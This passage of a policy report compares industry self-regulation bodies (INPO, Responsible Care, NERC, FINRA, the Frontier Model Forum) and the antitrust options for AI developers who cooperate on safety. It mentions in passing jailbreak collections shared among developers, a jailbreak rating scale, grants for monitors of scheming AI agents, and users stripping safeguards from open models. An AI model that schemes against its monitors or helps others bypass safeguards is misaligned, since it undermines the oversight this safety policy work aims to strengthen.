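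Within weeks, 13 companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new fund for OpenSSL and other neglected projects. These pledges came to $3.9 million, and more companies joined later. There was no agreed budget to compare this with, but the man who managed OpenSSL's finances thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers, and the fund initially paid for two.

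In December 2021 a serious flaw in Log4j, another free program used in a great many products, became public. In May 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation, the fund's successor, published a mobilisation plan with ten lines of work, at a cost of about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged a little over $30 million, which was much more than in 2014 but only about a fifth of the plan's cost. The amount they delivered may differ from the amount they pledged.

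These companies were at least as rich as the oil companies, but the sums they contributed were tiny beside the $1 billion for well containment. The most obvious difference is that a company could keep using the software whether or not it paid, and no regulator required it to contribute to OpenSSL before opening a website. Open-source security is close to a pure public good, and the companies funded it roughly as one would expect, in bursts after each security alarm.

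### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

The AI industry's main joint organization so far is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord, are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, doesn't lobby, and has a board made up of members' representatives. To qualify for membership, a developer needs a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under the Forum's *Membership* criteria, a firm must also publish how it evaluates risks and promise financial support for at least three years. The three-year commitment gives the Forum some protection against sudden departures. The Forum is still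 small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure would be $500,000 per member if all six paid the same.

Most of the research money is in the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in October 2023. The philanthropic donors are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund at $12 million but does not give the companies' share. It lists two rounds of grants:

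| Round | Recipients | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | $4 million | about $330,000 |
| Second (November 2025) | 11 | over $5.2 million | about $470,000 |

About 77% of the $12 million had therefore gone to researchers a little over two years after the fund began. Some of the delay came from the fund's administration. The fund requested proposals for its second round in late 2024, but the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over and awarded the grants about a year after the call for proposals. It chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

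SecureBio used one of the grants to develop a 322-question test on practical problems in virology laboratories. Developers can use it to check whether a model would help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Good tests of this kind are cheap by the industry's standards, and every developer can run them.

The change of manager raises a question about the fund's independence, because an outside institute used to run it and a body whose board consists of AI companies now does. Some recipients also have other ties to the members. Apollo Research, for example, has a grant to build monitors for scheming by AI agents and is one of the four evaluators that OpenAI has brought into its laboratories. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they add to the pressure on researchers to soften criticism.

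The $12 million fund equals 37 minutes of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. Grants are a closer comparison, and members have been willing to give more individually than they have contributed together. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the UK Alignment Project alone is worth more than 60% of the fund.

The fund has not grown much since it began. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects that remove urgent obstacles in safety and security research. Going by the two rounds, no more than $2.8 million is left, enough for about six grants the size of those in the second round.

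### Sharing warnings

The Forum has made more progress on sharing information, which is easier for its members than contributing money. In March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch, members signed an agreement to warn one another about weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and newly found abilities that could cause great harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. All six members are parties to it, according to the Forum's director (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

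In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members share most of what they find or only what is convenient. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the group, which would help with the weakest-link problem because one of them may be the developer that most needs a warning. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export law.

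Warnings are more useful if everyone grades them the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a first version of a common scale. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Comments are open until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

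Five members issued statements supporting the scale, but Meta did not. The omission may mean nothing, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products. A board that includes both Meta and Anthropic will probably agree more easily on how to describe a jailbreak than on when a developer must delay a model.

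This may be one reason why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards authority, although the Forum already works on standards. 李 describes the new authority as an attempt to create a body with more power to enforce its standards and take part in testing. He also quotes a sceptic who had worked on Forum matters and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation.

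### What the working vehicles had in common

The containment company and SEMATECH both settled on technical work outside their members' main area of competition. Oil companies compete over where to drill and how cheaply, but none wins customers by being better at capping a ruined well. SEMATECH found similarly neutral work when it turned to suppliers' machines. For AI developers, grading jailbreaks and building tests for dangerous biology are similar, but a shared data centre full of scarce chips is much closer to what they compete on.

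Having few founders also helps. Four oil companies were able to announce a plan within days of BP closing the well, and let others join on terms the four had already set. Fourteen companies managed to found SEMATECH, but a government paid half the cost. The Forum began with four members and now has six, so the number of members isn't what has kept its fund small.

The penalty for staying out is a more likely explanation. An oil company without containment equipment couldn't expect a drilling permit. A chip maker outside SEMATECH faced a milder penalty, missing the chance to steer research that the government half funded, and three members left anyway. Companies that gave nothing to open-source security lost nothing, and a developer outside the Forum misses some confidential warnings. Roughly, the harsher the penalty, the more money was raised. Four cases that differ in so many other ways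 can't prove that the penalty made the difference, but the incentive to free-ride would predict this pattern.

An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to show that it has access to adequate independent testing before it releases a model. For a company that expected to earn $100 million a week from the release, a $30 million share in a testing centre would cost less than three days' delay. If the rule, like the oil regulator's, required access to testing rather than membership in a particular centre, smaller developers could set up a centre of their own.

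Someone would still have to define "adequate". The oil regulator required each company to calculate the worst flow its well could produce, and could compare that with the containment system's capacity. There is not yet a comparable figure that an AI regulator could require.

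## Inspection and standards bodies run by an industry

An industry can inspect its own members against standards for adequate safety that they have agreed on. Inspectors visit each company and grade it, and a company with a bad grade faces some penalty until it improves.

Voluntary bodies have difficulty penalizing members, because a member can resign rather than accept a penalty larger than its membership is worth. Suppose ignoring a standard saves a firm $20 million, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing. The firm will comply only if being caught would cost it more than $40 million. But if membership is worth $5 million to the firm, it will resign rather than pay more than that. An outsider, such as an insurer, a large customer or a government, therefore usually has to make membership valuable enough for penalties to work.

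### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

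INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. Some are INPO staff, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other companies' plants. The team watches operators and repair crews at work, reads maintenance records and interviews employees. It then discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

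In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees writes that INPO kept the grades from the public, but its president showed them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, with each company named. An executive whose plant had the worst grade had to sit among people he had known for years while they saw it.

The secrecy is meant to encourage candor, since an engineer will probably describe a mistake more freely to a colleague from another plant than to a newspaper. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, keep secret the reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. But the secrecy also means that people living near a plant can't tell whether the inspectors are too lenient.

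Plant owners risk higher insurance premiums, as well as embarrassment, if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades them poorly. They buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly, which uses INPO's grades in setting premiums. The insurer also requires them to belong to INPO. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could have trouble keeping its licence to operate.

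The companies also had a financial interest in one another's safety. Under federal law, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other plants have to contribute. From 1988 the maximum was $63 million per reactor, paid in instalments, so the owner of four reactors could owe $252 million for an accident at another company's plant. Rees's title refers to the wider shared risk that a second serious accident anywhere might turn the public against every plant in the country.

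Even so, INPO sometimes needed the regulator. It had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had retired early. INPO had recognised the trouble first, but the government's order stopped the plant from earning money. The companies had set up INPO in nine months, but it took more than seven years after that for it to become able to help remove a chief executive.

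Safety improved a good deal during those years. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Each shutdown, though not itself an accident, means something has gone wrong and puts extra strain on equipment and operators.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the regulator also required better control rooms, emergency procedures and operator training. Operators were gaining experience, and companies already had a reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns because they are expensive. Every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Rees makes a good case that INPO changed how executives behaved, but his evidence comes largely from interviews and documents, which can't separate INPO's effect on safety from the effects of other changes in the 1980s.

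INPO's inspections can also miss serious damage. Neither INPO nor the government had caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found it in March 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

### Chemicals

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Like the nuclear companies, chemical makers worried that one firm's disaster would damage them all. Canada's chemical association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes on subjects such as pollution prevention, emergency response and process safety.

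In the early years, each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider had to check the report, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They then scored each plant by the percentage its releases were above or below that estimate. Finally, they combined the plant scores into a score for each company and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

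Member companies improved more slowly than non-members. They also tended to have better-known names and to have polluted more for their size and type before they joined. This makes sense if nobody checks on members, because a polluting company with a famous brand gains the most from looking responsible and risks little by joining.

Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that the programme slowed any of them down. Companies also report their own toxic releases, and members might have reported theirs more thoroughly than non-members did. But a later study that used a different method had a similar result. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

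The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that the codes helped companies do what was already in their interest. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and gets the whole industry into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention.

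In 2002 the American association decided to require certification by outside auditors, rather than accept a company's own declaration that it followed the programme. It gave members until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and return every three years.

However, the auditors certify a management system. They check, for example, that the company sets targets, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes, but they don't require its emissions to fall by a particular amount. A company could pass with careful procedures and modest targets. The evidence on whether certification reduces pollution is weaker than the evidence that the earlier version failed, so it is reasonable to treat outside auditing as necessary but not to assume that it is enough.

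### Electricity

By contrast, the standards of electricity companies in the United States and Canada covered the right subjects fairly well, but nobody could enforce them. The industry created a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), in 1968, three years after a large blackout. NERC wrote rules for operating the shared grid and relied on companies to follow them voluntarily.

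Shortly after 2 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio failed, and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had let grow too tall. Other lines then overloaded and shut off in turn. By about 4:13, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

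A joint American and Canadian task force investigated and, in an interim report in November 2003, listed six violations of NERC's standards, four by FirstEnergy and two by the organisation that coordinated the regional grid. FirstEnergy, for example, did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, as it was supposed to, and did not warn neighbouring companies that it was in trouble. The task force also found some of the standards so vague that companies could interpret them in their own favour. The first of the 46 recommendations in its final report was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

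NERC agreed. It had been asking Congress for such a law since before the blackout, because it could do little except write to the companies it saw breaking its rules.

Congress passed the law in August 2005. It left NERC, the industry-based body, to draft the standards because grid engineers knew more about the subject than federal officials did. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard or send it back, and can order NERC to write one on a neglected subject. Once approved, a standard applies to every company that owns, operates or uses the main grid, including those that have not joined NERC. The maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

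The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the 2003 blackout. This was slow, but it would probably have taken longer if NERC had not already spent decades writing voluntary rules. Many of the new standards were versions of those rules. An industry can therefore do useful work by writing careful standards before the government can enforce them.

The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show the risk of leaving a safety standard voluntary. After a cold spell in 2011 forced many power plants in the region to shut down, federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing. NERC turned the advice into voluntary guidance. Ten years later, frozen equipment was again a main cause of the failures, and more than four million homes and businesses lost power. NERC and the federal commission then introduced mandatory cold-weather standards.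 The 2021 storm was much more severe than the one in 2011, so following the guidance wouldn't have prevented every failure.

### Brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation funded by fines and its members' fees, oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, tests and registers brokers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Because these powers rest on statute, FINRA is a weaker example of an industry policing itself than it first appears.

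A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that could discipline their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law now requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to such an association, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the only one for ordinary brokers. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

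FINRA's fines depend on its membership requirement. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue a broker to collect an unpaid fine. It seldom needs to, because a broker who refuses to pay can lose the right to stay in business. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. American courts expect a government agency to supervise a private body more closely when that body has more power over companies.

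Supervision is also useful because a self-regulator may protect its members. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police its members who were dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. Many of them avoided quoting certain prices, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers profited, and trading became more expensive for investors. It took academic research and government investigators to expose the practice. The self-regulator agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

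### When self-inspection has worked

| Body | Who checked | Cost of failing or leaving | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | staff and peers | dearer insurance, possibly the licence | large safety gains, cause uncertain |
| Responsible Care before certification | each company itself | very little | members cut pollution more slowly than non-members |
| NERC before 2007 | NERC and regional councils | criticism | violations contributed to the 2003 blackout |
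| NERC since 2007 | auditors under a federal regulator | heavy fines | companies can no longer opt out |
| FINRA and its predecessor | its own examiners | the right to trade | real discipline, with a serious lapse in the 1990s |

The penalties that worked came at least partly from outside the industry. INPO is the closest example here to a voluntary success, but it operated alongside a federal regulator that could close plants, a federal insurance requirement and a law that made each company pay for the others' accidents. The regulator enforced minimum rules. INPO pushed companies to exceed them and could criticise a manager's attitude, which is difficult to write into a regulation.

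Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. A nuclear engineer can recognise a badly run control room, and anyone can measure the distance between a power line and a tree. When a standard is vague, as some of NERC's were, a company and its inspector can disagree in good faith about whether the company has met it.

Another condition is that companies lose when a competitor has an accident. In 1979 most American nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by teaching its neighbour how to run a reactor and gained none if the neighbour failed. AI developers, however, compete for customers. Suppose an accident at one developer cuts everyone's sales by 10%, and many of that developer's customers then move to its rivals. A rival with $20 billion in sales loses $2 billion from the general fall, but if it gains $3 billion from the customers who move,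 it ends up $1 billion ahead. It would still have reason to fear a disaster that could bring down the industry, but a moderate accident elsewhere might help it.

### The planned standards authority for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the public idea to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA as an alternative to a new federal agency. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three firms were already discussing a joint body by then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

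Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for SAFA:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the developers' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor of models or developers needs

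Nobody agreed on what many AI pledges required, and the third task could fix that. If developers have promised "robust" security, for example, SAFA could specify which employees may copy a model's weights and how often the defences must be tested. The fourth task is already late for some companies, because signatories of the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and will probably choose them before SAFA has decided who is qualified.

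By 4 December 2026 the founders had not announced SAFA's opening. A launch on 31 December, at the early end of their target, would come 170 days after Hassabis's proposal. That would be faster than INPO's launch, but INPO's experience suggests that opening an organization takes less time than the work that follows.

FINRA is an odd model for the current plan, which resembles it much less than the stalled version with federal oversight did. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against an industry standards body. SAFA would now start without government oversight, though some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. Without a statute, SAFA would have FINRA's tasks but lack the membership requirement that makes FINRA's punishments work.

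Stan notes that the companies have not explained how SAFA would enforce its standards. If a member expected to earn $100 million a week from a model, obeying a SAFA order to delay it by four weeks would cost $400 million. The member would obey voluntarily only if leaving SAFA cost it at least as much, and no insurer, customer or government has said it will treat members and non-members differently. A bank or hospital system that bought only from members would give developers a reason to stay. SAFA could also limit itself to smaller demands, such as prompt incident reports, which members might accept to protect their reputations.

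Critics have focused on the lack of government enforcement. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, made a similar point about the White House accord, calling self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026).

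Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of SAFA's sponsors, largely agrees with them. In June, he argued for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, with the power to block or reverse a model's release. In November, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic may see SAFA as a temporary measure, or as a way to write standards that a law could later adopt. NERC's history gives some support to the second idea.

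It is also undecided whether SAFA will test models itself. Some members of the working group think the US government's testing centre lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and want SAFA to run additional evaluations. This would add examiners, but a body that writes the standard, runs the test and depends on money from the companies it tests would need unusually strong protection from their influence. SAFA would also have a reason to defend its test results if a model it had passed later caused harm.

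Speed is another difficulty. Robinson said that the time between model generations is now measured in weeks. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the plant changes little between visits. An AI inspector on that schedule would miss many models, so SAFA would have to test each important model as it appears, or inspect how a developer trains and secures its models in general and accept that it won't see most of them. The second option is cheaper, but it has the same weakness as Responsible Care's certification, since a good process can still produce a dangerous model.

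SAFA's choice of leaders will affect how independent it looks. For chief executive, the working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR is itself an outside evaluator of AI developers, so SAFA could end up setting qualifications for an auditor whose founder advises it.

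### Who would have to join

SAFA plans to set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first group, though they could come under its standards later if their models become capable enough. The companies had not decided how membership would work.

Some people in the industry fear that this will shut out open-model developers. A small developer could have to follow rules that three much larger competitors wrote before it was allowed to join. They also worry about cost. If meeting the standards costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this objection to Amodei's proposed legislation, calling it "regulatory capture". He thought large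 developers could absorb the fixed costs but the rules wouldn't work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

A standard could also exclude open models by accident. For example, SAFA might require every developer to monitor how customers use its model and cut off anyone who misuses it. Anthropic can do this because customers reach its models through Anthropic's own computers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't, because users run the model on their own machines. The standard would effectively ban open models, even though it would seem like common sense to the three founders.

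But if SAFA exempts open models to be fair to their developers, it may leave out some of the models that most need inspection. Safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and alter, partly because users can remove the safeguards. A developer also can't recall published weights if a tester later finds a dangerous ability, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

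Basing the threshold on what a model can do, and charging small companies lower fees, would reduce the conflict. A small model that can't help with a serious cyberattack would be exempt whether it was open or closed, and a very capable one would need testing before its developer released it. SAFA could also let open developers meet a standard in another way, such as by showing that a model has no dangerous ability even after an expert has retrained it to remove its safeguards. Open developers would have more reason to trust such rules if they had a vote in writing them.

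## Antitrust law and permission to cooperate

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, even through a standards body. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between rivals under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court won't consider the companies' reasons for making them.

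A pact on spending or release dates can work much like a pact on price. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on their next model, mostly because each expects the other to. If they agree to spend $7 billion each, together they save $6 billion, neither falls behind the other, and their customers get weaker models. They would save the same money whether their motive was safety or profit. The same applies to the earlier example in which six firms give up computing power at once, since their customers can't easily go elsewhere.

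Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their loss. If companies agreed to a two-month delay that cost 30 million subscribers $5 a month each, the subscribers would lose $300 million and could collect $900 million. They could demand the whole amount from any one of the companies, which would have no right to make the others contribute. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, though they usually reserve these for price-fixing and similar cartels.

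Good motives are a poor defence in antitrust cases. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation to find out.

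Courts and officials also have reason to doubt companies that cite safety as a reason to cooperate. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay them, by agreeing that none would get ahead of the others. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

### From warnings to slowdowns

Sharing technical threat data carries little antitrust risk. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how a hacker got past a model's safeguards, both can fix the weakness, and neither learns the other's prices or plans. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange such warnings.

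A joint testing centre carries moderate antitrust risk. Courts normally apply the rule of reason when firms pool money to do something none would do as well alone, but the centre's staff could learn a good deal about members' plans. For example, they might know that one member's model is two months from release, and another member that found out could use this to time its own release. The centre can reduce this risk by reporting results only to the developer concerned and keeping product managers off its committees. Each developer should also decide alone whether to release a model after a bad result.

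A testing centre or standards body can also raise antitrust problems if it shuts out a competitor. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld its victory. Developers of open models could bring a similar case if the planned standards authority, SAFA, wrote a standard that only closed models could meet. Restricting access can also attract criticism. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by the newsletter writer aicentral, cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might break the Sherman Act because members get a model that nobody else can use.

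The riskiest agreements slow development or divide up chips. A joint centre can buy chips for its own use, but if its members also agreed how many chips each could buy for itself, they would be close to allocating a market. Felstead compares several designs for a pause that starts when a model fails a safety test. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact to stop could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each developer to sign its own contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product.

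A pause among rivals will hold only if they know what they have promised, check on one another and penalise anyone who cheats. Terms that provide for this would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

### Permission short of an exemption

A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department before starting and ask for a business review letter. The department replies publicly, saying whether it currently intends to sue. It has offered to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents, although it can take longer. The engineering standards body IEEE asked about a new patent policy in September 2014 and got a favourable letter four months later.

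The letter states only the department's present intentions. It doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments or customers, and the department can change its position, as it partly did about IEEE in 2020. By September, three people had led the department's antitrust division in 2026, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the president had nominated a fourth.

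The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, whose original 1984 version helped SEMATECH, protects companies against private lawsuits. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research, development and production under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing an agreement also limit any damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount. They don't need approval and can start work at once.

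A joint testing centre might well qualify as research, but a promise to delay a product would not. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the Act's protection only partial and argues that firms are safer investing together in safety research while each sets its own timetable. If SAFA qualified as a standards body, which requires open and balanced procedures, the limit on damages would protect SAFA but generally not the rival companies that helped write its standards.

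Companies that share threat data can rely on a statement the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies saw little antitrust danger in properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as signs of an attack or ways to block it. The statement took effect immediately and required no application. It is only guidance, though judges may find it persuasive.

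Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives such exchanges an antitrust exemption. The exemption would probably cover a warning about a model that helps hackers, but not one about a model that helps someone grow a virus. The Act is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has voted to extend it to 2035 as part of a defence bill, which was still stuck in the Senate in early November.

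### A section 708 agreement, step by step

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection than any of these, because it covers conduct that might otherwise be illegal. The government has to supervise the companies throughout.

1. The president finds that conditions exist which may directly threaten the national defence or preparations for it. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.
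2. The president usually delegates the work to a Senate-confirmed official. That official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC's chair at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
3. The official's agency publishes rules for making and running such agreements, also with the Attorney General's approval.
4. Companies and officials develop the text at meetings announced at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs them, the Justice Department and FTC are represented, and somebody keeps a full transcript. The public can normally attend and comment.
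5. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must then find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publish that finding.
6. Once the agreement is in force, officials supervise the companies' meetings, and the companies keep records that the antitrust agencies can inspect.
7. The agreement expires after five years unless the government repeats the certification and the finding.

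A participant that follows these rules has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, both for carrying out the agreement and for helping to develop it. It also has a defence against breach-of-contract claims if the agreement causes it to break a contract during an emergency. For example, a supplier that diverts masks to hospitals under an agreed plan could use this defence if sued by a retailer that had ordered them first.

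The section provides a defence rather than immunity, so a company can still be sued and must prove that its conduct was within the agreement. It loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. A side conversation about prices is not protected, because it is outside the agreement. The section also does not protect a company from claims about patents, trade secrets or defective products, or from foreign antitrust law.

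### How long the fast route takes

In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 to let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Justice Department was also speeding up its business reviews at the time, so the two routes can be compared.

| Date in 2020 | Business review | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | antitrust agencies promise answers within seven days on pandemic requests | |
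| 27 March | | president delegates the authority |
| 4 April | five medical distributors get a favourable letter | |
| 21 May | | FEMA holds a public meeting on the draft |
| 17 August | | agreement takes effect |
| 7 December | | first plan of action, on protective equipment |

The section 708 agreement took 143 days from the delegation. It was a framework, so companies still needed a plan setting out what they would do. The first plan took another 112 days, for a total of 255 days, even though there was a national emergency and the agency had published its rules for such agreements in 1981. Four more plans followed in May 2021.

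The distributors received their letter eleven days after the agencies announced the faster procedure. Their request was easier to approve because they were working with FEMA under close supervision. The letter gave them much less protection than the later agreement, but it was enough for them to begin, and hospitals needed masks immediately in April 2020. An AI testing centre could likewise start with a review letter and seek a section 708 agreement only for activities that need an antitrust defence.

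In the second case, President Trump found in mid-June 2026 that bottlenecks in munitions production could harm the national defence, and gave the defence secretary authority under section 708. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, had been working on a voluntary agreement since about September 2025. Defense Daily also reports that the move took nine months to prepare.

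The finding is only the first step. If the Pentagon then matched FEMA's 143 days, its agreement would have taken effect in early November 2026, about fourteen months after Cadenazzi began. The total could be shorter if part of the nine months went into drafting and informal preparation that made the later steps quicker.

*Michael Cadenazzi* (Edwards, 2026) lists what the munitions companies would be able to discuss, including engineering, materials, electronics, training workers and qualifying new parts. Cadenazzi said that companies couldn't have such conversations unless the government provided the framework. For both weapons makers and AI developers, the details that would help them fix a shared weakness are often commercially valuable. But the Pentagon is the munitions makers' main customer and wants them to produce more. The Attorney General would find it much harder to approve an agreement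 between AI developers to produce less.

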